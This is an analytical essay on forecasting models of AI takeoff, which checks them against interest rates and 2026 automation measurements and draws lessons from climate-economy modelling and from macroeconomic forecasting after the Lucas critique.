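Chow and colleagues grant several exceptions. If AI makes the future much more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution. In their formula that allows for risk, uncertainty of 20 percentage points in annual consumption growth lowers the interest rate by two points when e is 1. Rates might also stay the same if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, or if AI creates new goods that keep money as valuable as it is now. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. None of these exceptions applies to the prospect of extinction, which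 should raise rates in every model Chow and colleagues considered.

The economist Caleb Maresca went further and built a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans drops to near zero, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). This can happen if the gains from AI go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares, while those who set the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend. Like GATE, the model shows only that an outcome is possible, but that is enough to refute the claim that low rates must mean slow growth.

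Real interest rates have risen. The ten-year US rate was 1.88% on 19 March 2026 (Multpl, *10 Year Real Interest Rate*, 2026). Later that month, Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's growth expectations did not show up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). By 2 December the rate had reached 2.91% (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026). The highest value in Multpl's record up to March was 2.89%, in November 2008. Thirty-year bonds sold in August at a real rate of 2.973%, the highest at such an auction in almost 25 years (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026).

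If the ten-year rate would be 2% without AI, then 2.91% corresponds to about a 15% chance of the jump in the table. But nobody knows what the rate would be without AI, and there are plenty of other explanations for the rise:

- Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, links high real rates to heavy bond sales by governments and AI companies.
- Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, finds that spending on data centres pushes rates up, though weak investment in housing offsets this for now.
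- MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) attributes November's rise to fears that the US central bank would raise rates to fight inflation.
- Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, blames government deficits, because long-term rates hardly moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November.

Two of these explanations involve AI, but through a different mechanism from the one Chow and colleagues have in mind. Borrowing to build data centres raises interest rates whether or not anyone expects to be rich.

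Looking only at the days around AI news removes some of the other influences, and this evidence goes against the prediction. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. US bond yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

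In a simple model like Chow and colleagues', this means the average release made investors expect either slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited wealth. Andrews and Farboodi also consider Maresca's explanation, and the possibility that good news about AI makes government debt safer by improving public finances. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

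Many estimates of the US natural rate, the real interest rate that remains once temporary disturbances have faded, have risen by about a percentage point since 2020. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether AI news explains the rise by adding up the changes in four estimates over the three-day windows around AI releases. Each of the four fell over these windows, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

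Nobody can currently infer investors' expectations about AI from the level of interest rates, because too many other factors can move a rate by one point. These other factors could not easily produce a rate of 10%, so the absence of such a rate is fair evidence that investors do not consider explosive growth within ten years nearly certain.

GATE's figure for 2027 fits observed interest rates much worse. If consumption grew 23% that year, the formula gives a real interest rate of about 24%. Yet in early December 2026 investors were lending to the US government for two years, a period that includes all of 2027, at 4.86% before inflation. These investors clearly did not expect the growth that GATE's defaults imply, though they could be wrong.

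Investment in AI implies different growth expectations from those implied by bond prices. Andrews and Farboodi cite work by Wachter and Wachter, who reversed GATE's reasoning and asked what growth would justify the amounts that large technology companies are actually investing in AI. Combined with the industry's own forecasts, the spending implied high expected growth, but with great uncertainty. The two findings may differ because the executives who order data centres are not the investors who set the price of government bonds.

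### Measurements from 2026

Interest rates are at best evidence of what investors believe about AI. Several measurements published in autumn 2026 bear on the assumptions of takeoff models themselves.

Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. This estimate is a direct check on how fast the models let the supply of chips grow, and the slowdown fits GATE's assumption that rapid expansion has a rising cost. It is a less direct check on the size of the largest training run, because companies also use chips to serve customers and run experiments. If training runs grew only as fast as chip sales, the wait in the one-line formula would be 27 years instead of 21.6. The estimate cannot test the models' assumptions about how much work AI can do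 with a given amount of compute, which matter more to their dates.

OpenAI estimated in November that its agents had completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks given to them in October that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23% in March. This supports the assumption that AI is steadily taking over longer research tasks. But staff choose which tasks to hand over, so 46% is not the share of all such research that AI could do, and the mix of tasks may have changed since March.

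The variation between kinds of work may be more informative. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. Forecasts based on time horizons assume that a task's length is a good guide to its difficulty for AI, and GATE ranks all tasks in a single order of difficulty. Differences this large do not refute either assumption, but they make a single number a poor summary of what AI can do.

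Anthropic's measurement is relevant to the most influential assumption, the curve that relates compute to automation. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. In GATE, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do. For that share to rise by 25 points, effective compute would have to grow more than fortyfold, which is hard to believe in six months. So AI research may be becoming automated much more abruptly than GATE assumes for the economy as a whole. The measurement is not very direct, though, because Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and leading work under supervision is not the same as doing it alone. If Claude was already doing much of this work in February and only became good enough to lead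 it later, the underlying change was more gradual.

The figure can also be checked against others. In November, Lifland and colleagues took METR's findings to mean that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. In GATE's research equation, with Epoch's default λ of 0.14, that speed-up requires 44 times as much input. But if AI supplied unlimited labour for 26% of research tasks, the effect at GATE's default setting for bottlenecks would equal only 2.1 times as much research labour, which would speed up progress by 11%.

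These numbers cannot all be right. AI may already do far more than 26% of the research, since 44 times the input would require it to do about 77%. Alternatively, the real speed-up may be much smaller than 1.7 times, or λ may be about 0.7, which is well within the range Epoch considers plausible.

The last possibility would matter a great deal for takeoff. Epoch took its λ of 0.14 from a study of a chess program, and a company with thousands of AI researchers may work quite differently. If λ is 0.7 and the returns to research stay at Epoch's default of 1.25, software that improved itself on a fixed stock of chips would double its efficiency about 9% faster each time, measured as the reduction in time from one doubling to the next. With Epoch's λ, the reduction would be only 2%. Both figures apply before any ceiling on software slows its progress.

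## What the dispute over climate-economy models shows

Epoch borrowed GATE's general form from climate economics, where researchers have built integrated assessment models since about 1990. Governments have used these models to justify regulations, and economists still disagree about whether they should. The best known is DICE (Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy), built by William Nordhaus, who also proposed the tests for an economic singularity.

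### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a price

Economists use DICE to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the monetary value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They run the model twice. In the first run, the economy produces goods and emissions, the emissions build up in the atmosphere and warm the planet, and an equation called the damage function converts the warming into lost output. The second run is identical except for one extra tonne of emissions in a chosen year. Consumption in later years is slightly lower in the second run, and the modeller adds up the differences, giving less weight to later losses.

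The discount rate determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At a rate of d, a loss t years from now is divided by (1 + d)^t. A loss of $100 a century away counts as $23 today at 1.5%, $8.50 at 2.5% and 76 cents at 5%. Most of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide comes decades after its emission, so the rate has a large effect on the total harm a model estimates.

The US government began to use official estimates of the value of lower emissions after a court case. In 2006 the agency that sets fuel economy standards put no value on lower emissions because it considered the value too uncertain. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that the value was "certainly not zero". A working group of government agencies then ran DICE and two other models, PAGE and FUND, through five scenarios for population, economic growth and emissions (Metcalf and Stock 2017, *Integrated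 Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*). In each scenario, the group ran each model with 10,000 random values for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, for a total of 150,000 runs at each of three discount rates.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later redid the calculation with newer science. The discount rates in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) are starting values that decline over time. The table shows the official averages for a tonne emitted in 2020.

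| Discount rate | Working group, 2016 (in 2007 dollars) | EPA, 2023 (in 2020 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $12 | |
| 3% | $42 | |
| 2.5% | $62 | $120 |
| 2% | | $190 |
| 1.5% | | $340 |

Lowering the discount rate from 5% to 2.5% multiplies the working group's estimate of the social cost of carbon by five, and lowering it from 2.5% to 1.5% nearly triples EPA's. New science and methods had a smaller effect, raising the estimate at 2.5% from $62, or about $76 after inflation, to $120.

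Unlike the compute needed to automate all work, the right discount rate could never be measured. Economists who take it from financial markets usually get a higher rate than those who think people born in 2100 matter as much as people alive now. The choice of whose losses to count also has a large effect. In 2008 the fuel economy agency recommended $33 a tonne for damage worldwide and $2 for damage within the United States.

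### Pindyck's case against the models

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that policymakers can learn "very little" from these models. He repeated the argument and replied to his critics in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2015).

Pindyck begins with how much freedom modellers have in choosing inputs. Nordhaus used DICE to get a social cost of carbon of $11 a tonne, while Nicholas Stern used PAGE to support policies that implied more than $200. Most of the difference came from the discount rate. The working group settled on 3% as its central rate because it was a middling number all the members could accept. Pindyck concludes that a modeller who already favours strict or lax climate policy can choose inputs that lead to it.

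He directs his harshest criticism at the damage function. In DICE it had this form:

L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

L is the fraction of output that remains after T degrees of warming, and π₁ and π₂ are constants. Pindyck says the equation was "made up out of thin air". Economists have measured what a hot year does to harvests, but nobody has observed an economy for decades after five degrees of warming.

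A small calculation shows why the form of the equation matters. Suppose π₁ is zero, and choose π₂ so that three degrees of warming costs 3% of output. Then replace T² with T³ and adjust π₂ so that three degrees still costs 3%.

| Warming | Output lost with T² | Output lost with T³ |
|---|---|---|
| 1°C | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 3°C | 3% | 3% |
| 5°C | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| 7°C | 14.4% | 28.2% |

At one degree of warming, the difference between the two equations is too small to detect in economic data, but at seven degrees one gives twice the loss of the other.

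Monte Carlo simulation doesn't help with this. If warming of one, three and seven degrees is equally likely, the average loss is 5.9% with the squared term and 10.4% with the cubed one. A million random draws would make each average more precise but give no reason to prefer either. Modellers also don't know which distributions to draw from. Pindyck had earlier tried three plausible distributions for warming, all with the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that people should pay to prevent it.

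Pindyck says that nobody learns anything from giving arbitrary distributions to the constants of an arbitrary equation. This goes slightly too far, because random draws can reveal bugs and interactions between inputs. But he is right that the share of runs that produce a result is not the probability of that result. In a later passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he recommends a simple sensitivity analysis of the key inputs instead. That would be easier to follow, though changing one input at a time could miss a threshold that depends on two of them.

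He also objects that the models provide no information about catastrophe. Modellers choose the constants to fit the common belief that one to four degrees of warming would cost a few per cent of output, so the equation's result for seven degrees is meaningless. Yet at ordinary discount rates, moderate warming does too little damage to justify a very strict policy, so the case for one rests mainly on the small chance of something much worse.

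Pindyck's last objection is that a large computer model makes guesses look like science. He compares such models with the "Limits to Growth" models of the early 1970s, which predicted economic decline as resources ran out. Those models left out the effect of rising prices, which lead people to use less of a scarce material and look for substitutes. Pindyck thinks people trusted the models partly because running them required a computer.

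He thinks models can be useful. The early ones, including Nordhaus's from 1991, helped economists understand how emissions accumulate, how that affects temperature and how temperature might affect consumption. He recommends a textbook-level account that Nordhaus based on DICE, but he objects to using the same equations to choose a tax rate.

### The replies

Metcalf and Stock base their answer on how governments work. An agency that compares the costs and benefits of a rule has to put some value on carbon emissions, and leaving them out means using zero, which everyone agrees is wrong. They want the number to come from a process that uses current science, that outsiders can repeat and review, that shows researchers what to study next, and that courts and politicians cannot easily dismiss. They think the working group met most of these conditions, and expect research to improve the damage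 functions.

The process gave little protection from politics. In 2017 President Trump disbanded the working group, and EPA kept the same models but switched to counting only damage within the United States and to discount rates of 3% and 7%. President Biden restored the group in 2021, and Trump disbanded it again in January 2025. Pindyck had warned that people could get almost any number from these models by changing a few inputs, and two administrations did roughly that, though openly.

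The dispute may also have mattered less in practice than either side implied. Metcalf and Stock wrote in 2017 that, as far as they knew, the social cost of carbon had never been the deciding factor in a major regulation.

According to Metcalf and Stock's summary, John Weyant, who has long compared such models, attributes the uncertainty mostly to gaps in scientific and economic knowledge and less to flaws in the models. His *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017) also separates highly aggregated models such as DICE from more detailed ones, which can describe ways of cutting emissions without combining all the damage into one figure. Pindyck's criticism of the damage function hardly applies to models without one. C2ES's *John Weyant* lists another of his papers, *Economic Models Provide Insights Not Numbers*. That title is a reasonable defence of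 modelling, but it doesn't help an agency that needs a number.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change* (Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, 2018) compared several models and found that uncertainty about population, productivity and climate sensitivity mattered more than differences between the models. If that were true in general, the random draws of a Monte Carlo simulation would capture most of the uncertainty. But the study could compare only existing models, and its three uncertain inputs did not include the constants of the damage function.

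A later review by Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, reached the opposite conclusion after collecting 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. Discounting and the constants in the damage function accounted for only 35% of the explained variation. Most of the rest came from the choice of model and its structure, such as whether warming lowers output once or permanently slows growth. After a century, a one-off 1% loss still leaves output 1% lower, while growth that is 0.1 percentage points slower leaves it almost 10% lower.

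This refutes Pindyck's claim that anyone who has settled on a discount rate "pretty much" has the social cost of carbon and hardly needs a model, but it supports his more important claim that nobody knows the right equations. Gillingham and colleagues' different finding is not necessarily a mistake, because how inputs and equations rank depends on which ones a study varies.

EPA has partly answered the charge that damage functions have no data behind them. It used three functions, one built from local data, one from national data and one from a statistical summary of earlier studies. At any given discount rate, the highest of the three results for 2020 is only 9% to 19% above the lowest. But EPA acknowledges that its estimates omit most effects of changing rainfall, damage from extreme weather and the crossing of critical thresholds in the climate. Close agreement between the three functions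 is no evidence about harms they all leave out, so it does not answer Pindyck's point about catastrophe.

Resources' *Estimating the Social Cost of Carbon* called Pindyck's criticisms important but objected that opponents of climate policy had misread them. Distrusting a model that puts the cost at $40 is not a reason to think the cost is zero, and Pindyck thinks the true figure is probably higher. Likewise, distrusting a takeoff model's date of 2030 is not by itself a reason to expect a later one.

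### Asking experts instead

Pindyck proposes asking experts about outcomes directly instead of modelling the steps in between. Suppose they think climate change has a 20% chance of reducing world output by 10% in fifty years, a 10% chance of reducing it by 30%, and a 5% chance of reducing it by 50%. The expected loss is 7.5%. The experts also estimate how far emissions would have to fall to prevent the worst outcomes. Dividing the present value of the avoided losses by the tonnes of avoided emissions gives an average social cost of carbon.

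Metcalf and Stock object that such a panel would be hard to check and that politicians would want to balance its membership. They also argue that barring the experts from using integrated assessment models would exclude much of the relevant knowledge. But Pindyck had written that experts could consult the models, so this last argument does not apply to his proposal.

He tried the method in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018). About a thousand people responded, and he kept 534 responses after removing incomplete answers and outliers. He then calculated a social cost of carbon for each person at a discount rate of 3%. The average was $174 a tonne for economists and $316 for climate scientists. About a third of the individual figures were below $100, and a few were above $1,000. Pindyck said he could not offer a single estimate.

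His results also depend on a choice of equation. To turn a group's stated probabilities into a social cost of carbon, he had to fit a curve to them. Three standard curves fit the economists' answers almost equally well but give $149, $262 and $348. The answers contain little information about the shape of the extreme tail, which drives the result, so this is the same difficulty he had found in the damage function.

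If nobody has theory or data about the effects of five degrees of warming, it is unclear what expertise a survey of experts draws on. A survey still has the advantage of showing how much the experts disagree, while a model built by one person contains one person's guesses. As a compromise, Howard and Sylvan (2016) propose keeping the models and using a survey of experts to set their inputs.

For AI, replacing models with opinion looks even less attractive. The dates AI academics have given depended heavily on how the question was worded, and the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise ended up so far apart that an average of their probabilities would be of little use to a government.

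### How a high-emissions scenario became the expected future

Climate researchers have also had trouble with the scenarios they feed into models. In 2011 they published four pathways for greenhouse gases so that different teams could run their models with the same inputs. The highest, RCP8.5, was named after the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it produces in 2100. It came from the upper end of the published scenarios without climate policy, and its designers did not say how likely it was. It required coal use to grow about fivefold over the century.

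Scientists had a good reason to use RCP8.5, because strong warming makes the effects easier to tell apart from natural variation. But it was the only one of the four pathways that assumed no climate policy, and many papers on the effects of warming began to call it "business as usual". Readers then took those effects to be what the world was heading for. In a 2020 article in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading. RCP8.5 leads to nearly five degrees of warming by 2100, and they estimated that existing policies would lead to about three.

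Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway in the same year by pointing out that its total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of actual emissions. This is weak support for its later decades, because the four pathways had barely separated by 2020. Their argument for using it up to the middle of the century was better, because until then it stayed close to the emissions implied by countries' policies.

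The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change kept a similar scenario in its 2021 report but said its likelihood was low. The researchers who designed scenarios for the next round of climate models dropped it because they judged such high emissions implausible now that renewable energy is cheap and many countries have climate policies. The EPA went further in its 2023 estimates and replaced separate scenarios with projections with probabilities attached. The working group had given its five scenarios equal weight, which is also a judgement about probability, though nobody had defended it as one.

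A default setting in a takeoff model can gain the same undeserved status. People can share a chart of GATE's results without Epoch's warning that they are conditional. Newspapers have already misread the AI 2027 scenario in a similar way, but its team soon corrected them. By contrast, researchers had used RCP8.5 for nearly a decade before its misuse became widely known.

### Rules for presenting a model

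Andrea Saltelli and 21 co-authors published a short manifesto on such problems in *Nature* in June 2020, when governments were relying on models of Covid-19. They ask modellers to test how far uncertain assumptions affect the result, to avoid complexity that the evidence can't support, and to say whose purposes and values shaped the model. They also warn that a precise number can lead people to overlook other explanations, and ask modellers to admit ignorance, even if that means giving no number.

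Their example of needless complexity is the safety model for the nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain, which also worried Oreskes and colleagues. It contained 286 smaller models and had thousands of inputs. Yet the time water takes to seep down to the waste was uncertain by a factor of a thousand, so the rest of the detail could add little.

AI modellers already explain many of their choices and admit doubts about their results, but they have tested their assumptions less well. The manifesto's warning about numbers is meant to prevent cases like the AI 2027 graph that did not come from the model. Very few of the thousands of people who could see its precise curve would have read the code.

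A modeller can also follow the manifesto's rules in form only, by adding a paragraph about uncertainty to a result that others will quote without it. Connor Chung's review of a book by Erica Thompson, of Thompson and Smith, quotes her warning that there is "equally a problem in trusting models too little". The rules are more useful for deciding how far to trust a particular result than for certifying that the model is sound.

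### Which AI equations resemble the damage function

Pindyck's criticism applies to some parts of a takeoff model much more than to others.

| Part of an AI model | Closest part of a climate-economy model | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can do with a given amount of compute | Damage function | Almost none near full automation; the end point comes from comparisons with brains and evolution |
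| Shape of the time-horizon trend | Damage function at high temperatures | Good data on the past, none on horizons of months or years |
| Research equation (λ and φ) | Climate sensitivity | Some theory, and historical estimates from a few kinds of software |
| Growth in the supply and performance of chips | Build-up of carbon dioxide | Records of sales, prices and factory construction |
| How much GATE's planner values later consumption | Discount rate | Partly a value judgement |

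The curve relating compute to automation is the closest match. In GATE it is a straight line when compute is measured in powers of ten, though no theory implies that it should be. In a simplified version, the share of tasks automated rises from zero to 100% over six powers of ten. Halfway along, the share is 50% on a straight line, but 25% if it grows with the square of the distance covered, so that progress starts slowly. With Epoch's default for bottlenecks and unlimited AI labour, effective labour is then 5.8 times its original level in the first case and 2.1 times in the second. Both curves have the same end points, so drawing the end points at random would not reveal this difference.

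The research equation has firmer support, but as with climate sensitivity, a small error in the strength of a feedback can have a large effect on the result. Warming melts ice and adds water vapour to the air, which causes more warming. In a standard formula, doubling carbon dioxide causes 1.2 / (1 − f) degrees of warming, where f is the strength of these feedbacks. The warming is 2.4 degrees when f is 0.5, 3.4 degrees when f is 0.65 and 6 degrees when f is 0.8, so a small error in f matters more the closer f is to 1.

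A steady software feedback loop follows the same formula. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply a strength of about 0.59, which makes software progress 2.4 times as fast as it would be without the loop. If the returns to research are 1.2 instead of 1, the strength is 0.7 and progress is 3.4 times as fast. The analogy holds only for strengths below 1. Climate scientists have good physical grounds for thinking that f stays below 1, but nobody can rule out an AI feedback loop that exceeds it. Progress would then keep accelerating, and the formula would no longer apply.

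AI modellers have no equivalent of the physics inside a climate model. Climate scientists can test how warming follows from greenhouse gases without knowing anything about the damage it causes, and their past projections of warming were fairly accurate. The growth in chips is the best-supported part of a takeoff model, but modellers cannot infer from it how much work those chips can do.

Takeoff models are less useful than DICE for analyzing catastrophe because they have no term for harm. DICE has one, although it works badly at seven degrees of warming. Anyone using GATE or Davidson's model to choose a safety policy therefore needs a separate estimate of the danger.

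AI modellers have two advantages over climate economists. First, the discount rate, which strongly affects the social cost of carbon, has no effect on the dates in Davidson's model or the AI Futures Model, because neither includes a planner who weighs the present against the future. Disputes about those dates are mostly about facts. Second, no court requires a government to include a date for advanced AI in its calculations, as one required a value for carbon. This greatly reduces the danger of a falsely precise official number. It also removes Metcalf and Stock's best argument for producing such a number, so an AI modeller who cannot defend a date can publish the relationships between the inputs without one.

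The larger advantage of takeoff models over climate-economy models is that evidence arrives sooner. Nobody is likely to observe the effects of five degrees of warming for many decades, if ever. The AI Futures Project had to revise its August 2026 forecasts after three months. Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads is already evidence about how automation begins, though not about whether the last tasks to be automated will be the hardest.

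When evidence arrives quickly, modellers are tempted to refit the model after each new measurement, and data used for fitting can't also serve as a test. They can avoid this by publishing predictions for the next few months before the results come in and keeping the old version available for comparison. AI modellers also have less time to learn than climate economists. A climate economist who was wrong in 1990 had decades to improve the damage function before the worst effects, but if the November forecasts are right, an AI modeller may get only a few more rounds of evidence before AI can do the research itself.

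## What macroeconomic modelling shows

Central banks forecast the whole economy several times a year and find out within a year or two how wrong they were. Unlike models of the atmosphere, their models also have to account for people who change their behaviour when a policy changes, and sometimes when they read a forecast.

### The Lucas critique

Suppose that a country's inflation has varied between 0% and 4% for years without any pattern, so workers and companies always expect 2%. When prices rise faster than people expected, companies earn more on each sale before wages catch up, and they hire more workers. Unemployment in this imaginary country follows the equation:

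u = 5 − 0.5(p − e)

Here u is unemployment, p is inflation and e is expected inflation, all in per cent. An economist with data only on unemployment and inflation will find that u = 6 − 0.5p fits perfectly, because e has always been 2. A government that trusts this simpler equation will conclude that it can hold unemployment at 3% by keeping inflation at 6%.

| | Inflation | Expected inflation | Unemployment by the simpler equation | Actual unemployment |
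|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy, average year | 2% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| First year of the new policy | 6% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Once people expect 6% | 6% | 6% | 3% | 5% |

The policy works for a year, and then the country has high inflation and the same unemployment as before. More data from the old years would not have helped, since all of it fit the simpler equation. The equation failed because it depended on people's expectations, which the new policy changed. Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976 against the statistical models governments then used to choose policies, and economists call it the Lucas critique.

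### Compute trends under a new policy

The one-line formula for the time until AI can do every task has the same weakness, because it treats the growth rate of compute as fixed. Compute has grown because investors expected AI to be profitable, governments let companies buy chips, and nobody limited the size of training runs. A forecaster who extends the trend assumes these conditions will continue.

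Suppose governments announce a permanent limit of 10^30 operations on any training run. With Epoch's defaults, the largest run reaches that size in the second half of 2033, and the formula shows no effect before then because it extends a trend and leaves out how people react to the limit. But investors who know that growth will stop in 2033 may refuse to pay for a chip factory that takes ten years to earn back its cost, and compute growth would then slow much sooner. If the limit instead took effect on a fixed date, companies might rush to finish larger runs before it.

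Rules on chip exports raise the same problem. In an invented example, a country's stock of AI chips doubles every year and its software efficiency triples, so effective compute grows sixfold. A foreign government then stops all chip sales to it. Extending the software trend gives threefold growth in effective compute, but developers who are short of chips have more reason to work on efficiency, rent computers abroad and design their own chips. If efficiency now quadruples each year, the rule slows the country less than the forecaster expected. Real developers might respond much less. The past trend in efficiency is poor evidence about how they would respond to a shortage, because it comes from years when chips were easier to get.

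GATE is partly protected from the critique because a planner chooses the level of investment, instead of investment following a trend. The planner will choose differently if a user changes what AI can do or how fast chip production can grow. But a single planner who decides for the whole world is a poor guide to how companies and governments would react, because the planner has no rivals and cannot move to another country. All the chips in GATE also belong to one world stock, so a user cannot model a ban on one country selling chips to another. Adding the taxes and subsidies that Golub requested would fill part of this gap.

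In GATE's optional setting for doubtful investors, the true limit of automation is always the highest one that investors thought possible, according to Epoch AI. Investors can therefore be too pessimistic but never too optimistic. This means GATE cannot produce a boom in which investors pay for data centres, discover that AI falls short of their hopes and stop spending, even though this is one of the more obvious ways for the compute trend to break.

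The investors in GATE also become confident of full automation rather easily. In Epoch's example, they start with a 50% chance that automation stops at half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it stops at 80% and a 20% chance that it reaches all of them. Once AI passes the halfway point, GATE divides the rejected 50% equally between the other two possibilities, which raises the chance of full automation to 45%. Under Bayes' rule, the two would keep their original three-to-two ratio, and the chance of full automation would rise only to 40%.

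### Models built to survive the critique

Lucas's remedy was to model the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as what people want and what technology allows, and to work out from these how people would behave under each policy. Economists developed this idea into dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models. "Dynamic" means that households and companies plan over time, "stochastic" that the models include random events, and "general equilibrium" that everyone's choices must be consistent with one another. Many central banks adopted such models in the 2000s.

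In 2007, Frank Smets and Raf Wouters published a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model of the US economy that forecast about as well as standard statistical models, or better. But Rochelle Edge and Refet Gürkaynak pointed out in 2010 that DSGE models, statistical models and human forecasters had all predicted US inflation and growth very poorly in the calm years before the financial crisis.

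Edge and Gürkaynak also explained why accuracy in those years was a bad test. If a central bank sees inflation heading for 4% and raises interest rates until it returns to 2%, the only movements left in the data are the ones nobody foresaw. A good forecast can therefore look useless afterwards because people acted on it.

INET's *The future of macroeconomics*, an essay by critics of the mainstream, makes the two usual complaints about DSGE models and the 2008 crisis. The models failed to predict the crisis, and because they did not allow for one, economists could not use them to explain it or to decide what to do. The second complaint is more serious. Hardly any forecasting method predicted the crisis, but a model in which banks cannot fail does not help economists understand or respond to a banking crisis even once it has begun. Deriving behaviour from households' and companies' goals had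 protected the models from one kind of error, but not from omissions.

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the Bank's published forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with what three models would have predicted from the data available at each date. The published forecasts combine several models with human judgement. The simplest of the three models, an autoregression, predicts a variable only from its own last one or two values. A Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) uses past relationships among twenty variables and almost no economic theory. The third, COMPASS, is the Bank's DSGE model. The table, taken from the report, shows each model's typical error divided by that of the published forecasts. A number above 1 means that the model did worse than the Bank.

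| Forecast | Autoregression | BVAR | COMPASS alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation, 1 year ahead | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Inflation, 2 years ahead | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Economic growth, 1 year ahead | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Economic growth, 2 years ahead | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth, 1 year ahead | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Wage growth, 2 years ahead | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A formula using one or two past values forecast inflation and growth two years ahead about as well as the Bank of England did with all its models and economists. The Bank's COMPASS model did slightly better on inflation, but the comparison overstates its accuracy. Staff tested the version introduced in February 2025, after they had improved its treatment of energy in response to the events of 2022. They estimated its parameters using only data available at the time of each forecast, but they chose its equations with hindsight.

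All the methods became much less accurate after the pandemic. The Bank's typical error in forecasting inflation one year ahead rose from 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 to 3.7 in 2022–25. In August 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at 4%, but in late 2022 it was 10.8%. When staff reran the forecast with actual energy prices, about half of the largest error disappeared, which showed that much of the failure came from the inputs. Climate scientists use the same method when they rerun old projections with actual emissions.

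Other global factors explain most of the rest of that error, but they cannot fully explain why inflation then stayed high. After 2022, the Bank's two- and three-year-ahead forecasts were repeatedly too low. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) accept that unpredictable shocks caused some of the errors, but they argue that the Bank was also slow to react. When a forecast is too low several times in a row, by a growing amount, the errors are evidence that a trend has broken. A method that checked for such runs of errors would have forecast inflation in 2021–24 substantially better. Forecasters of AI could use a similar rule, though they would have far fewer observations.

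### Five kinds of model

After 2008, many economists agreed that DSGE models had performed poorly but disagreed about what should replace them. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, called the models "seriously flawed" but "eminently improvable" (Central Banking, *Blanchard sees reformed DSGE as 'central' to future of macroeconomics*). He thought part of the trouble was that economists expected one model to do everything. Blanchard (2018) proposes five classes of model instead and argues that work on each can inform the others, but that trying to merge them has done more harm than good.

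Each purpose needs a different kind of model. A model for teaching has to be simple enough to follow. A model for forecasting only has to be accurate, so it can be purely statistical and explain nothing. A model for choosing a policy has to include whatever the policy acts on and still fit the data, which usually makes it large and untidy. The table sorts the AI models in the same way.

| Class | Purpose | AI models |
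|---|---|---|
| Core | A shared starting point that other models extend | None; the research equation comes closest |
| Foundational theory | Making a theoretical point, without matching the data closely | GATE; Whitfill and Wu's conditions for a software explosion |
| Policy | Comparing the effects of particular policies | None |
| Toy | A quick first answer that people can check by hand | The one-line formula for the wait; the formula for effective labour |
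| Forecasting | The most accurate prediction | Cotra's model; Davidson's model; the AI 2027 timelines model; the AI Futures Model; Kwa's model |

Some of these placements are debatable. GATE is as large as a policy model, and users can simulate a cap on training runs. But it has no companies, governments or prices, and its best-supported result, that fairly standard growth theory allows explosive growth, is theoretical. Davidson wanted to understand takeoff as well as estimate when it would happen. Kwa's model is small enough to be almost a toy model.

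The empty policy row is the most important one. People already cite these models in arguments about whether to slow AI down, but none of them was designed to compare ways of slowing it. A useful policy model would need at least two competing companies and two governments, each able to respond to the others, and it might not predict dates at all.

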